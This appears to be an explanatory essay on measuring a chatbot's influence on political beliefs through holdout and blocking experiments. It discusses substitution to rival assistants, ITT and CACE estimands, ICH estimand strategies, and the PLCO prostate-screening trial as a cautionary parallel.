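METR's first study, from early 2025, found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the new study, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks these figures probably understate how much AI helps, because the developers and tasks it helps most were more likely to be missing from the study.

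Refusal to join a trial is a different problem from noncompliance. Suppose A raises support for a policy by 8 points among heavy users and by 2 points among light users, and each type makes up half of A's users. The average effect is 5 points. Now suppose a researcher invites these users to a trial that bans all AI in one arm, and most of the heavy users refuse.

| A's users | Per 100 invited | Effect of A | Agree to take part |
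|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 50 | 8 points | 10 |
| Light | 50 | 2 points | 40 |
| **All** | **100** | **5 points** | **50** |

The average effect among the 50 who agree is (10 × 8 + 40 × 2) ÷ 50 = 3.2 points. If all of them then follow the rules, the first stage is 1, so the ITT and the CACE are both 3.2. Dividing by the first stage doesn't correct for the refusals, because the first stage measures only what people did after joining. The people who refused did so before the random draw, so they are missing from both groups. The comparison is therefore fair, but the estimate describes only people willing to do without AI.

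Reweighting could help. If the researcher knows that half of A's users are heavy users, giving more weight to the 10 heavy users in the trial brings the estimate back to 5. This works only if heavy users who agree to take part respond to AI in the same way as those who refuse. METR's developers chose tasks by how much they expected AI to help, and a record of past use wouldn't show those expectations.

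Some of METR's developers also left submitted tasks unfinished when the draw ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. These losses happened after the draw and mainly in the no-AI group, so the remaining tasks in the two groups are no longer comparable. Estimating a CACE can't correct for that either, because it requires an outcome for every task in the draw, or a good reason to think the missing outcomes resemble the rest.

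Zhao and colleagues' trial probably has a similar selection problem, because people whose jobs depend on ChatGPT may well want more than $40 a week to give it up. This could affect the results, since going without AI reduced loneliness more among people who had had an account for longer. Contractor and Reyes largely avoided the problem by advertising "a study on learning" without mentioning AI. Attendance at the first session was almost identical in the two groups, at 82.5% and 82.3%. Researchers can leave AI out of the advertisement for a one-hour session, but they can hardly do so when participants must agree to give it up for weeks.

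METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, or giving developers fixed tasks instead of letting them choose. It also considered allowing AI on all of a developer's tasks or on none. That design would give developers less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join. An ordinary holdout avoids these refusals because the provider quietly withholds its own chatbot.

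### Withholding two chatbots

A researcher can also measure substitution by randomly withholding the chatbot and its replacement independently of each other. In this *two-by-two design*, one group loses the chatbot, one loses the replacement, one loses both and one loses neither.

In the running example, A raises support by 5 points and B by 4. Suppose B's users go without AI when B is blocked, and everyone goes without AI when both are blocked.

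| Withheld | Use A | Use only B | Use no AI | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70 | 10 | 20 | 53.90 |
| A | 0 | 52 | 48 | 52.08 |
| B | 70 | 0 | 30 | 53.50 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50.00 |

The first two rows are the ordinary holdout, with a difference of 1.82 points. The last two rows show A's effect when nobody can replace it. Dividing their difference of 3.5 points by the 70% who use A gives an effect of 5 points compared with no AI. This is the average for all of A's users, including the 42 who would normally switch. Comparing the group that lost only A with the group that lost both chatbots gives B's effect in the same way, as 2.08 ÷ 0.52 = 4 points.

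The design also measures how much substitution reduces the estimated effect of A. Withholding A lowers support by 3.5 points when B is blocked and by 1.82 points when it isn't. The difference of 1.68 points is the share of people who switch to B, 0.42, multiplied by B's effect of 4 points. In the earlier calculations, a provider had to assume B's effect or take it from another experiment.

The estimate of 5 doesn't depend much on what the 10 loyal users of B do when they lose it. If they all moved to A, average support in the group without B would be 54, and (54 − 50) ÷ 0.80 is still 5. The estimate would then include those 10 people, so it would change slightly if A affected them differently from its usual users.

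People who switch to a third assistant are a bigger problem. Suppose that when both chatbots are blocked, 14 of A's 70 users turn to a third that raises support by 4 points. Average support in the group with both blocked is then 50.56, and the estimate falls to (53.5 − 50.56) ÷ 0.70 = 4.2 points. "B" therefore has to include as many rival assistants as possible, which in practice requires a block list like the one Zhao and colleagues used.

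Blocking rivals could also change how people use A. Someone who normally checks A's answers against B's would rely on A alone, and A might then influence them more than it usually does. The running example does not include this effect.

If only A's effect matters, the researcher can leave out the first two groups, block the rivals for everyone and withhold A from a random half. That takes about 800 people in each group, while measuring the 1.68-point gap takes about 6,950 in each of four groups because the estimate combines the random errors of four averages. A company can't block its competitors' products on its own, so it would need their cooperation or participants willing to install blocking software.

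A smaller design recruits only people who use A and randomly assigns them to keep all their assistants, lose A, or lose every assistant. In the running example, average support in these groups is 55, 52.4 and 50, so support is 2.6 points lower for people who lose A and 5 points lower for people who lose every assistant. About 1,700 people in each group would be enough to detect the 2.4-point difference between losing A and losing every assistant.

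### Changing the chatbot's behaviour

Another option is to leave everyone with a chatbot and vary its behaviour between groups. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla did this in their eight-week experiment on quiet persuasion. Participants had little reason to look for a replacement because nobody lost access to a chatbot. They may have used other assistants, but random assignment makes that use similar across groups unless the altered behaviour drives people away.

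Such a trial measures Y(A′) − Y(A), where A′ is the altered chatbot and A the ordinary one. If the ordinary chatbot raises support by 5 points and the altered one by 6, the trial will find an effect of 1 point, and if both raise it by 5, it will find no effect. The small effect in the eight-week experiment is therefore only what the quiet argument added to the ordinary chatbot's effect. It is good evidence about the danger of a company covertly slanting its chatbot on one issue, but it doesn't show that chatbots in general have little influence.

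An ordinary chatbot may substantially influence people without trying to persuade them. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports a trial in which people discussed conspiracy beliefs with an AI that argued in different ways. Belief fell by 11.6 points when the AI was not instructed to persuade but could give relevant facts and counterarguments. This was within about half a point of the drop when the AI set out to persuade, although the uncertainty range for the difference runs from about 4 points in one direction to 5 in the other. The effect was much weaker when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

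These comparisons can show which features of a chatbot's answers change people's minds. *Just the Facts* suggests that evidence matters more than persuasive intent. The comparisons also suggest that an unmodified chatbot is a poor stand-in for a no-AI condition, because people get facts and counterarguments from it every day.

Outside AI use can still dilute a trial that varies a chatbot's behaviour. If people take only a quarter of their questions about a tax to the study's chatbot and the rest to Gemini, the trial alters only a quarter of the AI advice they receive. People may also switch to other AI tools if the change is too obvious. If the chatbot began refusing to discuss taxes, people with tax questions would go elsewhere, and the experiment would become a holdout for that one topic.

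### Remedies from practitioners

The 16 practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed several ways to keep AI out of a control group. Researchers can hand out restricted laptops or block sites on the network. They can run the two groups at different times, or recruit people from scattered places, so that participants are less likely to share what they learned. Several interviewees preferred rewarding participants for following the rules over relying on detection alone.

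Rewards for doing well at the task can backfire. Paskov and colleagues note that strong incentives make a study more like real work but also give the control group a reason to cheat. A belief survey has the advantage that, unlike a programming test, it has no right answers to reward. Rewarding people for abstaining is safer, but it gives them a reason to hide lapses, as in Zhao and colleagues' trial.

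Another proposal is to monitor the control group and remove anyone who breaks the rules, or to offer an amnesty after the study and exclude the people who confess. Monitoring and amnesty are useful, but excluding people would bring back the bias of a per-protocol analysis. It is better to keep the rule-breakers in their assigned group and use their reports to calculate the first stage.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way people influence one another. For example, if a husband can type his questions into his wife's account, the researcher should assign whole households. This makes contamination less likely, but the trial needs more people because members of a household tend to have similar opinions. The paper also recommends using the same model version throughout the study.

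One interviewee pointed out that companies often release new products in stages anyway. If a company randomly decides who gets a feature first, the people who wait form a control group, and nobody loses a tool they already rely on. Those waiting may therefore be less likely to look for a substitute, though they could still use a rival's version. The comparison ends when the company finishes the release.

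Whatever the design, readers need to know what the control group could use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. When such a test compares a model with people, the standard requires the report to state how much time they had and what resources they could use, such as the internet. For full marks, the report must also describe how the researchers motivated them and any problems with following instructions.

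McCaslin and colleagues wrote the main standard for benchmark tests, not for trials that give people AI, but these requirements would suit a no-AI condition well. A report on a holdout could list which assistants the experiment blocked and on which devices, whether search summaries stayed on, and how many people are known to have used AI anyway, rather than stating only that participants had no access to AI.

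### Strictness and realism

Paskov and colleagues note that short, tightly controlled studies make it easier to identify what caused a difference but may not reflect how people use AI, while longer studies in natural settings leave more room for contamination. A strict ban may also change more than AI use. Someone who loses every assistant for two weeks, while colleagues keep theirs, has to find new ways of working at short notice and may ask those colleagues for help. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 7.7% of the two-week group's comments about their social lives mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some of the people they turned to may have passed on what a chatbot told them.

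How strictly a trial should exclude AI depends on the research question. A trial testing whether AI influences beliefs at all should remove as much AI as possible, including search summaries, even if that makes the trial somewhat less realistic. To measure how much assistants add to ordinary internet use, it is better to leave the summaries on, because they are now part of ordinary search.

A provider could run a large holdout alongside a small strict trial and use each to check the other. The holdout covers typical users but allows switching, while the strict trial prevents most switching but includes only volunteers. If the strict trial has the three groups described above, one of its comparisons takes away A but leaves the rivals, which repeats the holdout among volunteers. In the running example, that comparison and the holdout would both estimate that A adds 2.6 points for its users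 when they are free to switch.

If heavy users had mostly refused to join, as in the earlier table, the volunteers' figure would be lower. It would be about 1.7 points if A had an average effect of 3.2 points, the rival were 80% as strong and the same 60% switched. Because that differs from the holdout's 2.6, the provider would have reason not to apply the strict trial's result to all users. A match would be encouraging but not conclusive, because volunteers could be both less influenced by A and less likely to replace it, and these differences could cancel out.

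## Which question a holdout result answers

In the running example, 1.82, 2.6 and 5 points are all correct answers to different questions about chatbot A's effect. None of them measures AI's overall effect on public opinion.

| Question | Estimand | Running example | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes if this provider withdraws its chatbot in today's market? | ITT | 1.82 points per eligible user | A random draw and a survey |
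| What does the chatbot do to its users, compared with what they would otherwise do? | CACE for "used A" | 2.6 points per user of A | The same, plus logs of who used A |
| What does using AI do, compared with using none? | Average of Y(A) − Y(N) among A's users | 5 points per user of A | Blocking the rivals, or making assumptions about them |
| What do all assistants together do to a society's beliefs? | The difference between the same society with AI and without it | Unknown | Comparing whole communities |

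### Who needs which answer

A regulator deciding whether to suspend one chatbot, as Italy's did in 2023, needs the ITT. The regulator can't stop people from switching to a rival, so the estimate should include substitution. But the ITT measures the effect of withdrawing the chatbot from a few more users, and withdrawing it from everyone could have a different effect. Rivals might run short of computing capacity or raise their prices, and users would tell each other which alternatives to use.

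The CACE for A suits a school choosing between assistants, or anyone comparing companies. A company could also call it the fairest measure of its own influence, since a user who would have heard much the same from a rival is little affected by choosing A. But every rival can make the same argument. Suppose five assistants share the market, each raises its users' support for a policy by 5 points, and everyone who loses access to one moves to another. If all five companies run flawless holdouts, each will find an effect of zero, although their users' support is 5 points higher than it would be without AI.

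The comparison with no AI would reveal those 5 points. The argument against it is that hardly anyone can avoid AI now that its output appears in search results and office software. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues adds that a control group always has some technology, and that people stop calling older tools AI. For example, programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so the meaning of "no AI" in a trial of an assistant, and therefore the result, depends on which earlier tools the control group keeps.

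The reply to this objection is that an influence common to all assistants disappears from any comparison between them. Another interviewee describes a related "boiling frog" problem, in which a large overall change can go unnoticed because the reference point moves gradually. The objection is sound for decisions about a single product, but weaker for decisions about all assistants at once, such as a law on how they may answer political questions. Legislators considering such a law need to know how much assistants influence people in total, which no single company's ITT can measure.

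Even if no one in the holdout group uses AI, the comparison leaves out effects that people pass on to one another. Suppose AI raises its users' support for a policy by 5 points, and what those users then say and write raises everyone's support by another 3. Users' support has risen by 8 points in total, but the 3 points reach both groups and cancel out, so the measured effect is 5. The total could also be less than 5 if opponents of the policy notice the shift and campaign harder.

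To measure the total effect, researchers would have to vary AI use across whole communities that have little contact with each other. Paskov and colleagues mention products that companies release region by region, which could help if the order of release is unrelated to local opinion. But regions of one country share national news, and a comparison between countries would have to account for their other differences.

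### Switching as an intercurrent event

Drug trials raise the same choice of question when patients take something other than their assigned treatment. *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), also called E9(R1), is a guideline from ICH, the international council that harmonises rules for testing medicines. It tells researchers to settle the question before they design the trial. It uses the term *intercurrent event* for something that happens after treatment starts and affects what an outcome means or whether it exists, such as a patient stopping the drug, taking a different one or dying. A user in the no-AI group who opens Gemini in week two is like the patient who takes a different drug.

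ICH does not treat these events as defects to avoid in a trial, because they also happen in ordinary medical practice. Researchers can also define an event by its extent, such as taking an extra drug for longer than a set period. A provider could similarly count only users who spend more than an hour a week with a rival, or only those who ask it about politics.

Under the *treatment-policy strategy*, the provider uses everyone's final answer whether or not they opened Gemini. This treats switching as one of the consequences of losing A and gives the ITT of 1.82 points.

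Under a *hypothetical strategy*, researchers estimate what the user would have answered without opening Gemini. ICH requires them to specify the hypothetical situation, because "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication is unavailable or that the patient doesn't need it. Likewise, a student who can't get Gemini still has an essay due tomorrow and has to write it with a search engine, whereas a student who doesn't need Gemini may have no essay to write. Blocking the rivals, as Zhao and colleagues did, creates the first situation. In the running example, blocking them gives 3.5 points per eligible user, or 5 per user of A. The provider would also have to specify whether the student still sees AI summaries in the search results.

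ICH accepts some hypothetical questions of this kind, such as how patients would have done without a rescue drug that doctors had to keep available for ethical reasons. But it also asks researchers to show that the imagined conditions are relevant to a decision, so the guideline doesn't settle the dispute over whether a comparison with no AI is worth making.

A *principal-stratum strategy* limits the question to one stratum from principal stratification. The effect is 5 points for the 28 stoppers and 1 point for the 42 switchers. ICH warns against comparing just the people in each group who turn out not to switch. That comparison would bring back the bias of a per-protocol analysis.

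The treatment-policy strategy has the lightest data requirements, because the provider only has to survey nearly everyone at the end. A hypothetical strategy replaces the switchers' real answers with predictions. ICH says that data from before a switch, or from people who never switched, can support these predictions only under strong assumptions. Fleming (2025) criticises the many drug trials that have proposed hypothetical or principal-stratum strategies for their main results since the guideline appeared, objecting to how they use what happens after the random draw. When researchers can't agree on a reliable method for the question of greatest interest, ICH suggests that they can rely on a treatment-policy estimate and present the other estimate beside it with its limitations. For a chatbot holdout, this would mean leading with the treatment-policy estimate of 1.82 points, followed by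 a range for the effect compared with no AI.

### Beliefs that outlast the chatbot

Most people in a holdout will have used chatbots for months or years beforehand. Suppose A raised a regular user's support for a policy from 50 to 55 last year, and continued use would keep it there. The provider then withholds A for eight weeks, and the user doesn't replace it.

| How much of last year's change remains after eight weeks | User's support without A | Effect the holdout finds |
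|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5 points |
| Half | 52.5 | 2.5 points |
| Four-fifths | 54 | 1 point |
| All | 55 | 0 |

In the last row, the user formed an opinion because of A and would now keep it without A. The holdout gives the same result as it would for a chatbot that had never influenced anyone. Like Zhao and colleagues' trial, a holdout measures the effect of continued use and can miss most of the effect of first exposure.

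A provider could get closer to measuring the effect of first exposure by assigning people to groups when they sign up, as Facebook does for its advertising holdout. But many of them will have already used a rival, and those turned away may quickly start using one. The provider could also ask about a policy that the government announced after the holdout began. People's answers would still reflect their general political views, including any that AI had shaped, but their earlier conversations with AI could not have been about that policy.

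### People the estimate leaves out

The CACE for A excludes the 30 of every 100 eligible users who never open A and everyone without an account. If a school or employer gave these people access, A might influence them more than it influences current users, because they have seen less of its output, or less, because they distrust it.

Experience with AI may matter as well. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that complete novices would probably gain little from AI at first but could do much better after six months of learning to use it. That prediction was about task performance, and AI's influence on beliefs may not grow in the same way. People who learn to question a chatbot's answers might even become harder to persuade.

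An estimate for stoppers is even narrower. Stoppers could do without any assistant for eight weeks, so they may not have relied on A for much that mattered to them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration, and to specify the population, task, setting and AI system to which they expect the result to apply.

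### The same holdout a year later

When the substitution share rises, the ITT and the CACE for A fall even if the chatbot stays the same. Other changes in the market can lower them further. In the next table, A's effect compared with no AI stays at 5 points, and each row adds one market change to those above it.

| Change since the first holdout | ITT | CACE for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.82 | 2.6 |
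| The substitution share rises from 60% to 80% | 1.26 | 1.8 |
| B becomes as influential as A | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Search summaries start to raise support by 1 point among people who stop using assistants | 0.56 | 0.8 |

In the last row, both effects are less than a third of their original size, and a provider might wrongly credit its own safety work for the drop. ChatGPT is losing market share and AI summaries are appearing on more searches, so at least some drift in this direction is likely. The ITT could also rise. If B's maker retrained it to argue against the policy, for example, switchers would move further from A's users.

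Users also change. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that even the same participants would perform differently six months later, because they would be more familiar with language models. To separate changes in users and alternatives from changes in the chatbot, a provider could keep last year's version of A running for a small random group. If withholding that version has a smaller effect now than it did a year ago, the cause is a change in the users or the alternatives. Measuring AI use in both holdouts would help show which of the two changed.

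### A screening trial whose control group was also screened

A large American cancer trial shows how readers can mistake the answer to one of these questions for the answer to another. The Prostate, Lung, Colorectal, and Ovarian (PLCO) trial tested whether screening men for prostate cancer saves lives. *Mortality Results from a Randomized Prostate-Cancer Screening Trial* (Andriole, Crawford and colleagues, 2009) reports that 76,693 men at ten centres were randomly assigned between 1993 and 2001 to a group offered screening or a control group that received usual care. The trial offered the screening group a yearly blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) for six years and a yearly physical examination for four. After seven years, 50 men in the screening group and 44 in the control group had died of prostate cancer.

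Usual care often included the same blood test. The trial's designers first expected 20% of the control group to get one, and in 1998 they raised that figure to 38%. Surveys of small random samples put the yearly rate at 40% in the first year and 52% in the sixth, so the difference between the groups narrowed during the trial. The surveys counted only tests that men had received as part of a routine check-up.

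The first two rows below come from a later, fuller analysis, *Extended mortality results for prostate cancer screening in the PLCO trial* (Pinsky, Prorok and colleagues, 2017), and the third comes from another, *Assessing contamination and compliance in the prostate component* (2010).

| PSA testing during the trial | Screening group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Had at least one test | 99% | 86% |
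| Had a test in a given year of the screening phase | 84% | 46% |
| Average number of screening tests per man | 5.0 | 2.7 |

Andriole and colleagues named testing in the control group as one possible reason for the lack of a benefit, and noted that the seven-year data were compatible with anything from a 25% reduction in deaths to a 70% increase. Even so, many people took the trial as evidence that PSA screening does not save lives. In 2012 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises on screening, recommended against routine PSA testing, relying heavily on PLCO and a European trial. Screening rates then fell. Testing does have serious drawbacks, because it finds many slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed the patient, and treating them can cause incontinence and impotence. But the trial could not show that testing had no benefit compared with no testing.

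Part of the confusion came from how people reported the control group's testing. In Weill Cornell Medicine's *Study Used for Prostate Cancer Screening Guidelines is Flawed, Physicians Say*, the urologists Jonathan Shoag and Jim Hu explain that some accounts, including the task force's, gave about 50% as the share of controls who were tested at any point in the trial, while others gave it as the share tested each year. Shoag, Hu and a colleague reexamined the data and published their findings in 2016. According to the passage quoted in Discoveries in Health Policy's *New Data on the Ways "PSA Screening" RCTs Can Be Very Misleading* (2016), more than 80% of controls without repeated tests before the trial reported at least one during it. The share was close to 90% when the count included all controls and tests before the trial.

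The trial did compare more screening with less, since men in the control group had only about half as many tests as men in the screening group, so Shoag and Hu go too far in calling its results uninterpretable. After a median of about 15 years, the death rate in the screening group was 1.04 times that in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.24). Pinsky and colleagues interpret this as no benefit from organised screening over the testing men were already getting from their doctors. This ITT reading would help a health service decide whether to add a yearly programme, but it is of little help to a man deciding whether to be tested at all.

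Tsodikov, Gulati and colleagues (2017), in *Reconciling the effects of screening on prostate cancer mortality*, tried to estimate the effect of screening compared with no screening. They combined men's individual records from PLCO with those from the European trial, which had found 21% fewer prostate cancer deaths in its screening group. They estimated how intensively each group was screened, instead of treating it as either screened or unscreened, using the *mean lead time*, the average time by which screening brings a diagnosis forward. In one method, they calculated this from how far diagnoses in each group exceeded the rate expected from US figures for 1986, just before PSA screening began there.

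Lead times were similar in the two screening groups, at around four years on most estimates, but much longer in PLCO's control group than in the European trial's. Each extra year of lead time was associated with a 7–9% lower risk of dying from prostate cancer. At 8% a year, four years of lead time correspond to a reduction of about 28% (1 − 0.92⁴). Depending on how lead time was estimated, the screening that PLCO's screening group received lowered the risk by 27–32% compared with no screening.

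This estimate depends on a year of lead time being worth the same in both trials. Tsodikov and colleagues found no evidence of a difference, but they acknowledge they may have had too little data to detect one. PLCO's two groups showed no reduction, so the 27–32% relies heavily on the European results. A chatbot provider would be in a similar position if it corrected its holdout result using a smaller trial that blocked all assistants.

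Longer follow-up has brought the two trials' results closer together. *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era*, a recent review, gives PLCO's last reported death rate ratio, from 2019, as 0.93 (0.81 to 1.08). *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* gives the European trial's ratio after 23 years as 0.87 (0.80 to 0.95). The intervals overlap, so the trials no longer look contradictory, even without correcting for testing in the control groups.

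PLCO also had a version of the problem of earlier beliefs. About 44% of the men had had a PSA test before they joined, and this earlier testing had already removed some detectable cancers from both groups.

### What a null holdout result rules out

Suppose a holdout with 2,960 people in each group finds no difference in support for a policy. If answers vary as much as in the running example, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.27 to +1.27 points. The provider can reasonably conclude that closing A to a few more eligible users would change their average support by no more than about 1.3 points in either direction. Since 70% of eligible users use A, the corresponding limit for the CACE is 1.27 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.8 points.

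The limit on A's effect compared with no AI depends on what users in the holdout group did. The limits in the next table apply if the effects are the same for everyone and B changes the outcome in the same direction as A.

| Substitution share | Largest effect of A if B is 80% as strong | Largest effect of A if B is equally strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 9.1 |
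| 100% | 9.1 | No limit |

If nobody in the withheld group switched to a rival AI, the null result would be good evidence that eight weeks of A make little difference to this belief. If everyone switched to an equally strong rival, it would provide no evidence about AI's influence. A provider that hasn't measured AI use in the withheld group can't tell which case applies.

The average effect can also be zero when the effects on individuals are large. If A raised support by 5 points among half of its users and lowered it by 5 points among the other half, average support would not change, but users' views might have moved further apart or closer together. The provider can check for this by comparing the spread of answers in the two experimental groups, or by estimating the effect separately for people who supported the policy beforehand and those who opposed it.

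Substitution is especially a problem when a company hopes to find no effect. In most trials the researchers want to show that a treatment works, and anything that makes the groups more alike makes that harder. ICH notes that trials designed to show that two treatments are equivalent are different. Patients who stop their assigned drug or take another one can make the groups' results look similar for reasons unrelated to the drugs, which favours the conclusion the researchers want. The same problem arises when a provider cites a holdout that found no effect as evidence that its chatbot is harmless. The provider should have to show that users who were denied the chatbot mostly went without AI, or else limit its claim to the effect of its own product in the current market.

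### What a report should state

A report on a holdout should first define the treatment by specifying the chatbot, version, devices and duration. "Access to AI" is too vague, because a reader couldn't tell whether a user in the withheld group who opened Gemini had received the treatment. If the company updated the model during the study, the report should give the date. It should also list the tools that the withheld group could still use, including AI features in the provider's other products.

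The next item to report is measured AI use in both groups, along with how it was measured. ICH asks drug trials to report how many intercurrent events occurred in each group and when. For a holdout, this means the share of people in the offered and withheld groups who used each assistant, preferably by week, since people may switch more over time. The "50%" in PLCO had two meanings, which is a reason to report both the share who used a tool at least once and the share who used it regularly.

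The ITT should come before any CACE, with its confidence interval. Every CACE needs a statement of what counts as treatment and what the compliers did without it. ICH recommends choosing the main estimand in advance, so that a company can't pick whichever of 1.82, 2.6 and 6.5 suits it once the results are in. For the running example, a summary might read:

> The provider withheld one fixed version of A on all devices for eight weeks. Other assistants and AI search summaries remained available. In the offered group, 70% used A and another 10% used only B. In the withheld group, nobody used A and 52% used B. Support for the policy was 1.82 points higher in the offered group (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 3.09). This amounts to 2.6 points per user of A, compared with what those users would have done without it. Without A, 60% of them would have used B and 40% would have used no assistant.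 The holdout did not measure the effect of A compared with no AI. That effect would be between 2.6 and 6.5 points, before allowing for sampling error, if B changes support in the same direction as A and by no more than A does, and if A has the same effect on all its users.
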